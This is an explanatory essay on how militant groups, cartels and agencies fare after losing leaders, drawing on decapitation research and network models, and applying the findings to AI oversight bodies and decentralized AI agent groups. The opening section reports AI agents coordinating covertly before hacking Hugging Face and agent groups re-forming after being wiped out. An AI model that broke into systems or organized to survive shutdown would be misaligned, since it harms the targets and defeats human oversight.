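# What happens to organizations that lose key people, and what this means for AI oversight bodies and groups of AI agents

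## Key nodes, and what counts as an organization failing

Leader removal is the loss of an organization's head by death, arrest, dismissal or resignation. Some organizations stop working when it happens and others hardly slow down, and researchers disagree about why. Much of the evidence comes from security studies, where it is usually called "decapitation". In *Leadership Decapitation*, the political scientist Jenna Jordan assembled 1,276 cases from 1970 to 2016 in which governments arrested or killed the heads of militant groups. Companies and public agencies tend to lose their leaders more quietly. Biologists have also observed similar losses among baboons.

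Two questions about artificial intelligence depend on this evidence. The first is whether the bodies that oversee AI would keep working if they lost their key people. An oversight body is an office, board or team whose job is to check AI developers or AI systems. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the director of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, resigned in July 2026, which left federal AI oversight without a permanent head. The second question is whether anyone could shut down a group of AI agents that has no single centre. An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as running code or sending messages, without a person directing every step. *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (Kovacs,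 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 agents at OpenAI coordinated through an improvised message board before they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) describes successive groups of agents re-forming after each wipe-out.

People who ask about an oversight body mostly want it to survive the loss of any member, while people who ask about a runaway group of agents want to find the thing whose loss would stop it. Comparing agents with people is also complicated because an agent can be copied exactly, unlike a director. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can start another agent just like the last one.

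### A star and a ring

We can draw an organization as a network of nodes joined by ties. A node is one member, such as a person, an office, a computer, or an AI agent. A tie is whatever relation matters for the purpose, such as who reports to whom, who asks whom for advice, or which machine can send messages to which. A hub is a node with far more ties than most others.

An organization of ten nodes can be connected as a star or a ring. In a star, a central node has a tie to each of the other nine, which have no ties among themselves. In a ring, every node has a tie to each of its two neighbours, and no node is central. If the star loses its central node, the remaining nine are isolated, but if the ring loses any node, the remaining nine stay connected in a line. Both organizations lose one node in ten. The ring starts with only one more tie than the star, ten instead of nine, so its advantage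 comes mostly from how the ties are arranged.

A standard way to measure the difference comes from *On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964). Baran wanted to design a communication network that would still work after an enemy attack. He measured the network's survival as the share of stations that both withstood the attack and could still reach the largest group of surviving stations, so those stranded in smaller groups did not count.

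| Network | Nodes removed | What remains | Share of the original ten in the largest connected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | The centre | Nine isolated nodes | 10% |
| Star | One outer node | A star of nine | 90% |
| Ring | Any one node | A line of nine | 90% |
| Ring | Two neighbours | A line of eight | 80% |
| Ring | Two opposite nodes | Two lines of four | 40% |

If a member is lost at random, the star is nearly as safe as the ring, because nine times out of ten that member is an outer one. An opponent who knows the layout will target the center instead. The ring splits if it loses two members who aren't adjacent. Losing one member leaves the rest connected, but news travels more slowly because the greatest distance between any two members rises from five steps to eight.

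Baran proposed adding more links. In simulations of a grid of 324 stations, about three times the minimum number of links kept nearly all the surviving stations connected through very heavy damage. Past a certain level of damage, which network theorists call the percolation threshold, the network quickly fell apart.

A position that is dangerous for an organization to lose also gives power to whoever holds it. *Centrality and power*, a chapter by Hanneman and Riddle in a textbook on social networks, explains why, using a star network of seven people. The person at the centre has the most ties (degree) and so can turn to someone else when one contact refuses, while an outer member refused by the centre has nobody else to ask. The person at the centre is also the closest to everyone (closeness) and lies between every other pair (betweenness), and so can pass messages along or hold them back.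 In a star of ten, the centre lies between 36 pairs. In a ring, all positions are equal on all three measures. In *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality*, Borgatti and Everett raise the possibility of defining a centrality measure as one that gives the centre of a star the top score.

A star is risky, but it works well for as long as its centre does. Leavitt (1949), in *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, sat groups of five students around a partitioned table where they could pass written notes only through slots. Leavitt blocked some slots to impose a star (which the study calls a wheel), a ring, or one of two patterns in between. Each student held a card with five symbols, and the group had to find the one symbol that appeared on all five cards. Five groups worked in each pattern, and each group did fifteen problems. At their fastest, the star groups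 took 32 seconds on average and the ring groups 50. The star groups solved the problem with eight notes, the fewest possible, while the ring groups needed almost twenty even at their most efficient. All 23 star members who said that their group had a leader named the person at the centre, so being placed there was enough to make someone the leader.

The students in the ring liked their jobs better. They also made more mistakes than the others, but corrected 61% of them. One of the star groups got stuck for several rounds because the man in the middle mistook the incoming notes for finished answers and sent them straight out again. The experiment shows what an organization gains from a hub, and how one confused person in that position can stall the other four. It doesn't directly test the removal of a leader, because Leavitt never removed anyone.

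These drawings leave out the fact that people make new ties. Leavitt's students could not unblock a slot, but nine employees who lose a manager can phone each other within the hour, and one of them may be running things by the end of the week. Animals adjust too. *Contribution of Social Network Analysis and Collective Phenomena to Understanding Social Complexity* (Boyer and Ramos-Fernandez, 2018) reviews several cases, including a baboon group whose remaining members formed tighter cliques after its dominant females died. The star and the ring therefore describe only the moment just after a loss. What happens next depends on whether the survivors can find each other and whether any of them can do the missing member's work.

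### Four ways a person can be key

A person can matter to an organization for their formal authority, knowledge, or connections, or as a symbol. Some of these pass to a successor more easily than others.

Formal authority, the power to sign, hire, spend and give orders, belongs to the post, so it passes quickly to a successor. When CAISI's director resigned, the head of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, took over as acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). But appointing a successor doesn't transfer what the last director knew, such as the details of a half-finished evaluation or which engineer at an AI company would answer a call.

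Organization charts mainly record authority. According to *Six Myths About Informal Networks*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, any executive today would concede that the boxes and lines only partly reflect how things get done. In *The People who make organizations go*, Cross and Prusak (2002) identify four kinds of employee who provide the links that charts miss. Three of them, central connectors, boundary spanners and information brokers, matter because of whom they know, inside a group or across its edges. The fourth kind, peripheral specialists, may have very few ties, so a count of contacts would rank them near the bottom and understate how much expertise the organization would lose if one left.

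Counting a person's connections can also mislead, because someone with few contacts can still hold an important position in the network. Boyer and Ramos-Fernandez describe a group of bottlenose dolphins that split when one member left temporarily. Researchers had already worked out, from records of which dolphins spent time together, that losing that dolphin would leave the whole network more spread out. How much a person's contacts depend on them matters more than how many contacts they have. Losing someone with five contacts is more disruptive if those contacts know nobody else, because they then have no other link to the rest of the group.

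*Identifying sets of key players in a social network* (Borgatti, 2006) distinguishes the problem of finding the people best placed to spread something through a network from that of finding the people whose removal would break it apart. An oversight body should look for the first group when it wants a new testing rule to reach all its staff, and the second when it is planning for resignations.

A symbol is a person whose name holds the group together, such as a founder or a scientist whose reputation attracts recruits. President Obama called Osama bin Laden al-Qaeda's "leader and symbol". This is the only kind of importance that can outlive the person, because the group can keep using the name. Jordan notes that militant groups often call on followers to avenge a dead leader, and that attacks follow.

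Jordan's account of al-Qaeda has examples of the other kinds. Abu Yahya al-Libi, the deputy leader killed in a drone strike in 2012, was a highly experienced operator. Atiyah Abd al-Rahman, reportedly killed in 2011, was the link between bin Laden and the lower ranks. But one person can hold all four roles, and outsiders may not notice. Many analysts thought bin Laden was remote from daily operations until files from his compound showed that he was far more involved. The founding director of a small AI testing office could easily hold all four roles too, as the person who signs the agreements, understands the tests, has the companies' trust and is the reason half the staff applied.

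### Collapse, degradation, splintering and recovery

Four things can happen to an organization after it loses key people, so whether it failed needs more than a yes-or-no answer. In collapse, it stops functioning altogether. In degradation, it survives but does less, or does it worse. In splintering, it breaks into parts that carry on separately, as rivals or with no ties to each other. In recovery, it returns to something like its earlier level of work, perhaps with a different structure. One organization can go through several of these in turn.

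Suppose an office tests twelve AI models a year, and then its director leaves with two senior evaluators. The office tests four models the next year and eleven two years after that. A researcher who records only whether organizations still exist will count this one as a survivor. A second who compares the year before the departures with the year after will find that output fell by two thirds, and a third who waits longer will find hardly any effect. All three are right, because they measure different outcomes or measure at different times. If the two evaluators have meanwhile started their own testing firm, the total number of models tested by all organizations might even have risen.

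Observers of real cases disagree in this way. After bin Laden's death in May 2011, the US State Department judged that this and other losses had put al-Qaeda on "a path of decline that will be difficult to reverse". Ayman al-Zawahiri took over the next month, and the group went on to gain affiliates. Jordan concludes that it suffered periods of decline but no fatal harm. Whether al-Qaeda counts as having failed therefore depends on whether failure means degradation or collapse.

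The choice of outcome also changes the results for whole datasets. In Jordan's dataset, groups that lost leaders were no more likely to end than groups that did not. Their activity fell in some cases but rose among the most active groups. Even a rise is hard to interpret, because a weakened group may attack more to hide the damage. Activity counts are also hard to interpret in lawful organizations, because an oversight body can publish as many reports as before while investigating less.

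Legal existence can also be a misleading measure of survival. Many boards cannot lawfully act without a quorum, a minimum number of members. A board that has fallen below its quorum may keep its name, budget and website but be unable to decide anything, and a study that counts surviving organizations would still include it. Baran's measure, by contrast, can overstate failure, because a network that splits into two intact halves scores no better than one that has lost half its stations, even though each half might still do good work.

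Researchers give three main explanations of why some organizations survive losing key people and others do not. The first is that leaders hold organizations together by settling quarrels, directing the work and giving people a reason to stay, so removing the leader breaks the group. The second is that institutions outlast leaders when rules, records and formal positions allow a successor to step into the job. The third is that survival depends on network structure, so the pattern of ties and the lost node's place in it matter more than anyone's title or talent.

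## The case that removing leaders breaks organizations

Proponents of this view think some leaders do work nobody else in the group can do, and some groups are bad at finding replacements. Until 2012, most scholars of militant groups, including Jordan, thought that killing or arresting a leader achieved little or made matters worse. Two articles in the same 2012 issue of *International Security* challenged that conclusion. Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, measured how long groups lasted after losing a leader. Johnston, in *Does Decapitation Work?*, compared successful attempts on insurgent leaders with failed ones.

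### Why militant groups depend on their leaders

Most research on leadership concerns firms, and researchers have struggled to show that chief executives make much difference. They tend to be similar kinds of people, boards and regulators limit what they can do, and much of a firm's performance depends on markets they don't control. Price reasoned that losing a leader should do lasting damage only if the leader matters greatly to the group and is hard to replace. He argued that terrorist groups meet both conditions because they are violent, clandestine and built around values.

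Members of a violent group risk their lives together, which makes the group close-knit, and close-knit groups are more likely to become unstable when the leader changes. The leader of an illegal group also has no legal authority, so he has to rely on charisma to get people to obey dangerous orders. A deputy who takes over won't necessarily have that charisma.

Leaders of secret groups have reason not to write things down, because a manual or organization chart that would help a successor would also help the police. They also have a selfish reason to keep knowledge to themselves, since a well-trained deputy is a possible rival. Abu Nidal, who led the organization named after him, had 170 followers killed in one night because he suspected them of treachery. Few people under such a leader will have learned how to run the group.

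Leaders are harder to replace in groups that exist for a cause. A drug cartel can attract a new boss with money, even if the job is likely to get him killed, but a group with a cause needs someone who can persuade people to make sacrifices for goals that may be quite abstract. Often the founder also invented the group's doctrine. After West Germany arrested Andreas Baader, who led the Red Army Faction, younger members tried to take over. They may have been better managers, but they lacked his ideological standing and never gained the same control.

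Price thinks militant groups are vulnerable to losing their leaders because they combine three traits: they are violent, clandestine and committed to a cause. Cartels are violent and clandestine but exist to make money, and the cocaine trade continued after a US-Colombian operation killed Pablo Escobar, head of the Medellín cartel, in 1993. An AI oversight body would have at most one of the three traits, commitment to a cause. If Price is right, it should cope with losing its director better than a militant group would.

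### How long groups last without their leaders

Price tested the argument on 207 groups from 65 countries, all active at some point between 1970 and 2008. He generally required at least four attacks, one of them fatal, to exclude groups that barely existed. He counted a group as ended after two years without a violent attack. Governments killed or captured leaders in 204 cases. In another 95, leaders resigned, lost their posts to colleagues, died of natural causes or in accidents, or made peace with the government.

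Of the 131 groups that had a leader killed or captured, 93 (71%) had ended by 2008. Of the 76 that did not, 44 (58%) had. This comparison ignores timing, and a group that lasts thirty years has far more chances to lose a leader than one that lasts two. Price therefore used a Cox model, a method that medical researchers use to find out whether patients who receive a treatment live longer:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

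Here h(t) is the hazard, the rate at which a group ends at time t if it has survived until then. The baseline hazard h₀(t) is the same for every group. Each x is a characteristic, such as having lost a leader or having allies, and each β is a weight that Price estimated. For a yes-or-no characteristic, exp(β) is the hazard ratio. If 5 groups in 100 would normally end in a given year, nearly 20 would end with a hazard ratio of 4.

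Groups that had lost a leader ended at 3.6 to 6.7 times the rate of those that had not, depending on whether Price assumed the effect was permanent, lasted two years or lasted only for the year of the loss. He controlled for each group's size, ideology, allies and rivals, and for the wealth and political system of the state it was fighting. Small groups were no more fragile than large ones. Even so, only 40 of the 131 groups ended within two years of losing a leader. Price compares leader removal to chemotherapy, which has painful side effects long before the patient gets better.

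The effect also weakened with time. In the version of the model that allows for this, the hazard ratio is exp(2.17 − 0.073t), with t in years, so it falls from 8.8 at the start to 4.2 after ten years and 2.0 after twenty. Price concludes that the effect halves within a group's first ten years and may vanish at about twenty. Under the formula, the ratio takes almost thirty years to reach 1, which means no effect, so he presumably means that the estimate at twenty is too uncertain to rule that out. It is also unclear what t measures. Price mostly treats it as the group's age, which would mean that older groups withstand the loss of a leader better, but a footnote defines it as the years since the leader was lost, which would mean that the effect fades after the loss.

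Groups may be more likely to have their leaders caught when they are already failing. To address this, Price looked at leaders who died of illness or in accidents, which have nothing to do with how well the police are doing. Their groups were 2.5 times as likely to end as groups that had no such loss, although there were few of these deaths and the result falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). None of the groups ended in the year their leader died. Perhaps they had time to prepare, since several of the leaders had been ill for years, or perhaps much of the immediate damage after an arrest comes from the police campaign around it.

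Price's result on resignations is the most useful one for people interested in peaceful organizations. In the year a militant group lost its leader, the hazard ratio was 7.2 when a government killed or captured the leader, 5.8 when the group threw the leader out, and 4.7 when the leader resigned. The differences between these ratios were too small to be statistically reliable. If these results are right, losing a leader harms a militant group however it happens.

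### Attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed

Governments often target leaders when they are already close to winning or losing a war. Johnston therefore compared successful attempts to remove leaders with failed ones. The decision to make an attempt may depend on how the war is going, but whether it succeeds depends largely on luck. In 1916, for example, agents of a US Army expedition got into the camp of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa and poisoned his coffee. He drank at least half of it and was only slightly ill.

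Johnston searched news reports on 90 insurgent campaigns between 1975 and 2003 and found 118 attempts to remove a leader, 46 of which succeeded. The successes and failures came from similar wars, in countries with much the same income, level of democracy and terrain, though the successes tended to be in more populous countries. Because of these similarities, Johnston could estimate the effect of losing a leader by comparing outcomes in years with a successful attempt and years with a failed one.

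| Outcome in the year of the attempt | Success compared with failure |
|---|---|
| Campaign ended | 27 percentage points more likely |
| Government won | 32 percentage points more likely |
| Deaths in the conflict | About 86% lower, after adjusting for region and type of attempt |
| Insurgent attacks | About half as many, after the same adjustment |

The results for endings and victories hardly changed when Johnston added controls. The results for violence are less robust, because without the adjustments for region and type of attempt, neither deaths nor attacks changed by a statistically significant amount.

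Johnston added more than 800 campaign-years in which nobody made an attempt, to check whether successful attempts looked effective only because failed ones backfired, for instance by angering local people. A success made the campaign 28 percentage points more likely to end than in similar years without an attempt, while a failure made almost no difference. Johnston still warns that removing a leader is no "silver bullet" and works best as part of a wider campaign.

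Two of Johnston's findings are hard to reconcile with Price's. Removing a leader increased the chance of government victory more in campaigns that had lasted over ten years (46 points) than in shorter ones (28), whereas Price found that the effect faded as groups aged. Johnston had only 27 observations from long campaigns, though, and a campaign's length isn't the same as a group's age. He also found that a leader's death made a campaign about 38 points more likely to end, but that capture had no significant effect. If groups collapse because they lose what their leader contributed, capture should do nearly as much harm as death, and in Price's data it did. The best-known collapse in this literature, Shining Path's in Peru, also followed its leader's capture.

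### Shining Path after Guzmán

Abimael Guzmán, a university teacher, began building a Maoist party in the Peruvian highlands in the early 1960s. The party, Shining Path, went to war with the state in 1980, and by 1990 many people thought it might win. On September 12, 1992, a small police intelligence unit raided a house in a Lima suburb and arrested him and several members of the party's Central Committee.

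Shining Path had national, regional and local committees, and a finance committee that distributed money from the drug trade, but according to Palmer, in *Terror in the Name of Mao* (2005), all power ultimately came from Guzmán. He had founded the party, written its doctrine, set its strategy and settled its internal arguments, and he encouraged a cult around himself. He also feared a coup and had prepared none of his lieutenants to command in his absence. Days after Guzmán's arrest, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that he had no obvious heir because he had no rivals.

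Violence continued after the capture. Palmer reports that incidents fell by less than 10% in the next six months and then rose by about 15% in the first seven months of 1993. Yet in June 1993 the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the movement was in the worst crisis of its 13 years of war, that guerrillas had gone from countryside they once dominated, and that tourists were returning to a nearby town. By the end of 1994 Shining Path no longer threatened the Peruvian state.

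When the police arrested the leader, they also seized a computer with information on thousands of members, according to *A Theory of Terrorist Leadership (and its Consequences for Leadership Targeting)* (Freeman, 2014). They arrested more than 1,000 people within weeks, and within about three months they had caught 12 of the 19 members of the Central Committee. Any organization would struggle after losing most of its senior people and its membership records together, whoever had led it.

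Guzmán then called for peace from his cell. The party split between those who followed him and those who fought on under Óscar Ramírez Durand, who never inspired the same devotion. The split is better evidence than the arrests that the party depended on one man, because Guzmán caused it when he no longer controlled any part of the party. His continued influence may also explain why capturing him could do as much damage as killing him.

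The government had changed its methods too. From the early 1990s the army trained and armed peasant patrols, which had almost 236,000 members by 1993. Palmer thinks this may have been the most important change in the campaign. The army had begun to treat villagers better, and a 1993 law offered guerrillas help in rejoining society if they surrendered. More than 5,000 accepted. Palmer doubts that any one of the government's changes would have been enough alone, but he concludes that Shining Path could not have survived long without Guzmán because he held so much of the power. The case supports the view that losing a leader can change the course of a war, but it is much weaker evidence that this is enough to defeat a group without other measures.

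### What a leader supplies

Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, objected that Price treats every terrorist group as values-based and so cannot explain why some survive losing a leader and others do not. Freeman attributes the difference to what a particular leader does that nobody else in the group could do as well, which he argues is to provide inspiration and operational direction.

Everyone who supports a risky cause would benefit from its success, but each person who fights for it may be jailed or killed, so it makes sense for each to leave the fighting to others. A leader can inspire people to fight anyway, through personal magnetism or an ideology that explains what is wrong, who is to blame and what to do about it. Leaders also provide operational direction by choosing the strategy, planning particular actions, and managing recruitment, money and alliances.

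A group can stop depending on its leader to spread its message or run its operations. Followers can absorb the message from books, videos and rituals, a process the sociologist Max Weber called routinization. A growing group can also divide the leader's operational work among departments or leave decisions to local units. Freeman expects a group to be most vulnerable to losing its leader while it depends on the leader for both roles, and least vulnerable once it depends on the leader for neither. He illustrates this with Shining Path, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and the Armed Islamic Group (GIA) in Algeria.

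| What the leader still supplied | Leader lost | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Inspiration and operational direction | Shoko Asahara of Aum Shinrikyo, arrested in 1995 | Many members left, and the group took a new name and renounced violence |
| Inspiration only | Guzmán of Shining Path, arrested in 1992 | The party split and declined |
| Operational direction only | Cherif Gousmi of the GIA, killed in 1994 | The group replaced him fairly easily |
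| Neither | Abdelhak Layada of the GIA, arrested in 1993 | The group kept up its pace |

Freeman's account of Shining Path helps explain the odd timing of its decline. By 1992 Guzmán had left most day-to-day decisions to regional commanders. They could keep planning attacks after his arrest, and the figures for early 1993 suggest they did, but none of them could hold the party together.

Freeman presents these cases as illustrations, not proof, and claims only that a leader must be important for the loss to matter. A group might still lose a vital leader and recover because an equally gifted successor was waiting. Freeman also expects leaders to become less important as groups grow, but Price found that large groups were just as likely as small ones to end after losing a leader.

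It can be hard to judge in advance how much an organization still depends on its leader. Freeman concluded from internal al-Qaeda documents that Osama bin Laden could no longer control the group's affiliates and that others had taken over his message, so his death in 2011 would make little difference. Price drew the opposite conclusion from the files found in bin Laden's compound, and thought bin Laden's charisma would make him very difficult to replace.

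## The case that established organizations outlast their leaders

Like Freeman, Jordan expected al-Qaeda to survive Osama bin Laden's death, but she based her forecast on the kind of group al-Qaeda was. After the raid that killed bin Laden, she wrote for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point that the group was religious and more than twenty years old, and probably had more than 500 members. She had found that such groups rarely collapse when they lose a leader. They have officials who know their jobs, a community that supplies recruits and money, and a doctrine that members already believe, so they can continue under a new leader even if the loss hurts them badly.

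### Collapse rates with and without a loss

Jordan's evidence came from her 2009 study, *When Heads Roll*, which covered 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 in which governments had targeted the leaders of militant groups. Of the groups that lost a leader, 53% fell apart, compared with 70% of the groups that did not lose one. Like Price's raw percentages, these figures are not adjusted for how long each group had in which to lose a leader, so the difference may not mean that losing one helped a group survive.

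The gap varied with a group's age, size and type.

| Groups compared | Collapse rate of groups that lost leaders, compared with similar groups that did not |
|---|---|
| All groups | 17 points lower |
| Under 20 years old | 7 points lower |
| 20 to 30 years old | 20 points lower |
| 500 to 1,000 members | 46 points lower |
| Religious | 15 points lower |
| Ideological | 7 points lower |

Jordan gives most of these differences as percentages, but she seems to mean percentage points, because she describes the overall gap as "almost 20%". Her "ideological" groups include Marxists, fascists and white supremacists. A group can belong to more than one type.

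Age was the best predictor of whether a group collapsed after losing a leader. Groups less than ten years old were the most likely to collapse, and no group active for more than forty years collapsed. Groups with fewer than 100 members were also vulnerable. Price agrees about age but not about size, and in his data religious groups coped worse than nationalist ones.

In the larger dataset that Jordan used for her 2019 book, groups no longer appeared to benefit from losing a leader. Large, old, Islamist and separatist groups were still less likely than others to fall apart or become less active. Islamist groups were 2.87 times as likely as other groups to resume attacks within a year of losing a leader. But Jordan also found that removing the top leader reduced a group's activity more than removing other senior members did, so the top leader does seem to matter. This is consistent with her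 theory, which requires only that an established group can absorb the loss.

### How rules, supporters and doctrine fill a vacancy

Jordan attributes this resilience to bureaucracy, popular support and ideology. She calls a group bureaucratic if it has administrative staff, a hierarchy and settled rules, and makes different people responsible for different jobs. When the leader dies, the people who handle money or recruitment can keep doing so, and the chain of command shows who should take over.

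Price argued that secret groups avoid bureaucracy because paperwork helps the police. Jordan replied that many groups accept the risk. Documents from al-Qaeda in Iraq and its successor, the Islamic State of Iraq, show that they developed a bureaucracy anyway. Bureaucracy can make a group more efficient and help persuade local people that it is a legitimate authority. A lawful agency doesn't face this trade-off, because keeping records of its organization doesn't put its staff at risk of arrest.

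The Islamic State also made its leaders replaceable. Craig Whiteside, a specialist on the group, describes how in Tankel's *No Silver Bullets* (2021), a roundtable of reviews of Jordan's book. In June 2006 the United States killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the controversial Jordanian who had founded al-Qaeda in Iraq. The group replaced him with a little-known Iraqi bureaucrat and standardized how it chose leaders. Its doctrinal works set out what made a leader legitimate, including descent from the Prophet Muhammad's tribe, and the next leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, met the same requirements. Members therefore owed loyalty to the position, whoever held it.

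Jordan predicted in her book that the Islamic State would easily choose a successor if Baghdadi died. He was killed in 2019, the year the book came out. The group announced a new caliph under an assumed name, and according to Whiteside none of its provinces abroad renounced their allegiance. Her prediction is better evidence than an explanation offered afterwards because it could have turned out to be wrong.

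Popular support also helps, because a sympathetic community can supply recruits to replace members who are killed or imprisoned, along with money, shelter and information. Without recruits and money, a group would get little use from its rules of succession. Killing a leader can increase the community's sympathy, especially if civilians die too.

Ideology matters because somebody has to explain to members what they are fighting for. Religious and separatist ideas usually come from the surrounding community, which can keep teaching them after a leader dies. A small Marxist or fascist group may depend on its leader's interpretation, which few others can explain with authority. Jordan quotes Abu Muhammad al-Adnani, an Islamic State commander and spokesman, who said before he was killed in 2016 that America could win only by removing the Koran from Muslims' hearts. In the months after his death,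 the group still gained recruits, held territory and carried out attacks.

### Hamas

Jordan counts 81 incidents between 1988 and 2014 in which Israel targeted Hamas's leaders. Hamas has all three of the sources of resilience she identifies. It combines a bureaucratic hierarchy with local networks that have considerable independence. Its social services, schools and religious institutions have won it wide support among Palestinians, and its cause is both religious and nationalist.

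In 1996 Israel killed Yahya Ayyash, Hamas's chief bomb maker, and Hamas retaliated with four bus bombings that killed more than fifty people. In 2004 Israel killed Hamas's founder, Ahmed Yassin, and then his successor, Abdel Aziz al-Rantisi. Jordan writes for the Combating Terrorism Center that these deaths disrupted Hamas only for a time and increased its support by causing outrage, and that it won the Palestinian legislative elections in 2006. Hamas carried out more operations over the years, though they were perhaps less deadly.

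Parties win elections for many reasons, so the 2006 result doesn't show that the killings helped Hamas. If deaths per attack did fall, the group may have lost skills it struggled to replace, which would count as degradation. But Hamas kept finding new leaders and kept operating, which is mainly what Jordan set out to explain. Her count ends nine years before the October 2023 attack on Israel and the much heavier losses that followed.

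### Objections from reviewers

Jordan's account of Shining Path is harder to accept. She argues that the party withstood Guzmán's capture in 1992 because it had a working bureaucracy, a lot of popular support, and a doctrine so well established that it no longer depended on him. By the time Peru arrested his successor, Óscar Ramírez Durand, in 1999, the party had already lost many members and much of its structure.

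Shining Path didn't collapse in 1992, but it later split over Guzmán's call for peace, which suggests that it still depended on him. The case also shows why Jordan's theory is hard to disprove. She classes Marxist groups as vulnerable because their ideas depend on a leader, but if one survives, she can say that its ideas had become entrenched. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to measure how entrenched a group's doctrine is before the group loses its leader.

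The reviewers in the roundtable mostly admired the book, but Whiteside thought its figures for al-Qaeda in Iraq were badly wrong. Jordan relied on a database that listed five attacks by the group in 2006, while Whiteside had collected 1,104 statements that the group issued that year, more than 90% of which claimed at least one attack. He thought better figures would have strengthened her argument by showing that the group grew rapidly despite its losses. Still, an undercount this large casts doubt on any result that uses attacks to measure a group's strength.

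Megan Stewart, another reviewer, questioned what makes some groups resilient. Nine organizations account for most of the cases in Jordan's data, and many of them are Islamist or separatist. Governments may have targeted these organizations so often that they learned to protect their leaders and plan for succession. In that case, experience rather than religion would explain their survival. The Islamic State fits this explanation well, because it standardized its succession only after losing Zarqawi. Stewart's explanation is also more useful for designing organizations, because a succession plan is easier to adopt than a popular religion.

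Stewart added that rebel movements that control territory tend to be large, employ administrators and run public services. Jordan's results may therefore show only that such movements are hardier than small underground cells, not which feature protects them.

The third reviewer, Colin Clarke, wanted to know more about al-Qaeda's affiliates, such as those in the Sahel, which bin Laden's death barely affected. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, notes that several of the world's most lethal militant groups were still affiliated with al-Qaeda in 2024, thirteen years after bin Laden died. Clarke also suggested that groups recover more easily from losing a leader than from losing their supply lines. The roundtable includes no reply from Jordan.

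### Splintering and violence in Mexico

A group that survives losing its leader can also become more dangerous. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2010), Jordan warned that groups might become more lethal as younger, more radical leaders took over. Some of the most detailed evidence on violence after a leader's removal comes from Mexico, where President Felipe Calderón's government began targeting the heads of drug cartels in December 2006.

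By the end of 2010, the Mexican government had captured or killed 18 cartel leaders, who coordinate a cartel's business across the country, and 119 lieutenants, who run it in a particular area. *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Calderón, Robles and colleagues, 2015) examines what happened after these captures and killings, using monthly homicide counts from death certificates. It uses killings of men aged 15 to 39 as a stand-in for cartel killings because these most closely followed the government's count of drug-related deaths.

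Captures may be more common where violence is already rising, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. The researchers dealt with this in two ways. First, they looked only at municipalities where a capture took place and used the differences in when the captures happened. Second, they compared each of these municipalities with a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of municipalities that had no capture. They chose the weights so that the control's homicides matched the real municipality's over the five and a half years before the capture. If the two diverged afterward, the earlier trend could not be the reason.

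In the six months after the loss of a leader, homicides of young men were 31% higher than before by the first method and 36.5% higher than in the artificial twin by the second. Homicides of everyone else were about 34% higher by both. After six months, the researchers could no longer detect a clear increase in the same municipality. In neighbouring municipalities, however, homicides of everyone except young men were 30 to 34% higher in the second six months. The loss of a lieutenant made no clear difference to violence where it happened, and seemed to increase it only in nearby places with assets such as a port, an airport or a border crossing.

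Calderón and colleagues suggest several reasons for the increase. Subordinates may fight over the vacant post, and rival cartels may attack while the group is weak. Local gangs may also turn to kidnapping and extortion once nobody controls them, which would explain why people outside the drug trade died too. Cartels have plenty of candidates for the top job, but unlike the Islamic State, they seem to have no accepted way of choosing one.

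The study has little data on leaders. Its first comparison rests on 13 municipalities, and the researchers could follow only 8 of the 18 leadership losses for more than a year. They also could not fully separate the effect of a capture from that of army operations or cartel wars that began shortly before it. *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence* (Lindo and Padilla-Romo, 2015), an independent study of the same policy, eases this worry. It found that the first major military operations did not themselves increase homicides, and that captures had no effect on domestic violence or infant mortality, which a general breakdown of local life might have affected. FORRT, a group that catalogues attempts to repeat published research, records that a team reran the Calderón study in 2022 with the original data and code and reproduced 13 of the 15 claims it checked.

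Phillips (2015), in *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?*, found instead that violence fell at first and rose later, as cartels broke up and new groups moved into the market. The initial fall occurred only when the government arrested mid-level leaders, not when it killed them or targeted the head of the cartel.

After the cartel leader Ismael "El Mayo" Zambada was arrested in 2024, Sinaloa had some of the worst violence in Mexico in years. *Reducing Cartel Violence* (2025) models the effect of such shocks on two large cartels. In the model, both could recover even if violence rose to twenty or thirty times its usual level for six months. Removing a leader may therefore cause severe violence without coming close to destroying the organization.

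### Hezbollah since 2024

Few established groups have lost as many leaders at once as Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shi'ite movement founded in 1982. By Jordan's criteria it should be very hard to destroy, because it is old, large and religious, and runs a political party and an extensive welfare network. Israel had already killed one of its leaders, Abbas al-Musawi, in 1992, as Chatham House's *Hezbollah faces an uncertain future after the assassination of Hassan Nasrallah* (2024) notes. His successor, Hassan Nasrallah, led the group for 32 years.

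In September 2024 Israel blew up Hezbollah's pagers and walkie-talkies, killed its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and destroyed much of its military command. Israel then killed Hashem Safieddine, Nasrallah's designated successor. According to an analysis in Lawfare at the time, the damage had probably taken away some of the resilience that helps mature organizations survive such losses. Even so, Hezbollah filled the post through its own procedures. Nasrallah's deputy, Naim Qassem, ran the group for several weeks until its governing council chose him as secretary-general in October, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

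The Belfer Center's *Whither Hezbollah?* (2026) describes the change of leader from Nasrallah to Qassem as a move from charismatic to institutional leadership. Nasrallah was a gifted speaker, whereas Qassem is a systematic bureaucrat who has written at length about the group's doctrine. Qassem can't match Nasrallah's appeal, but he can offer followers a religious explanation of their losses, in which defeat is a divine trial and patience is a duty.

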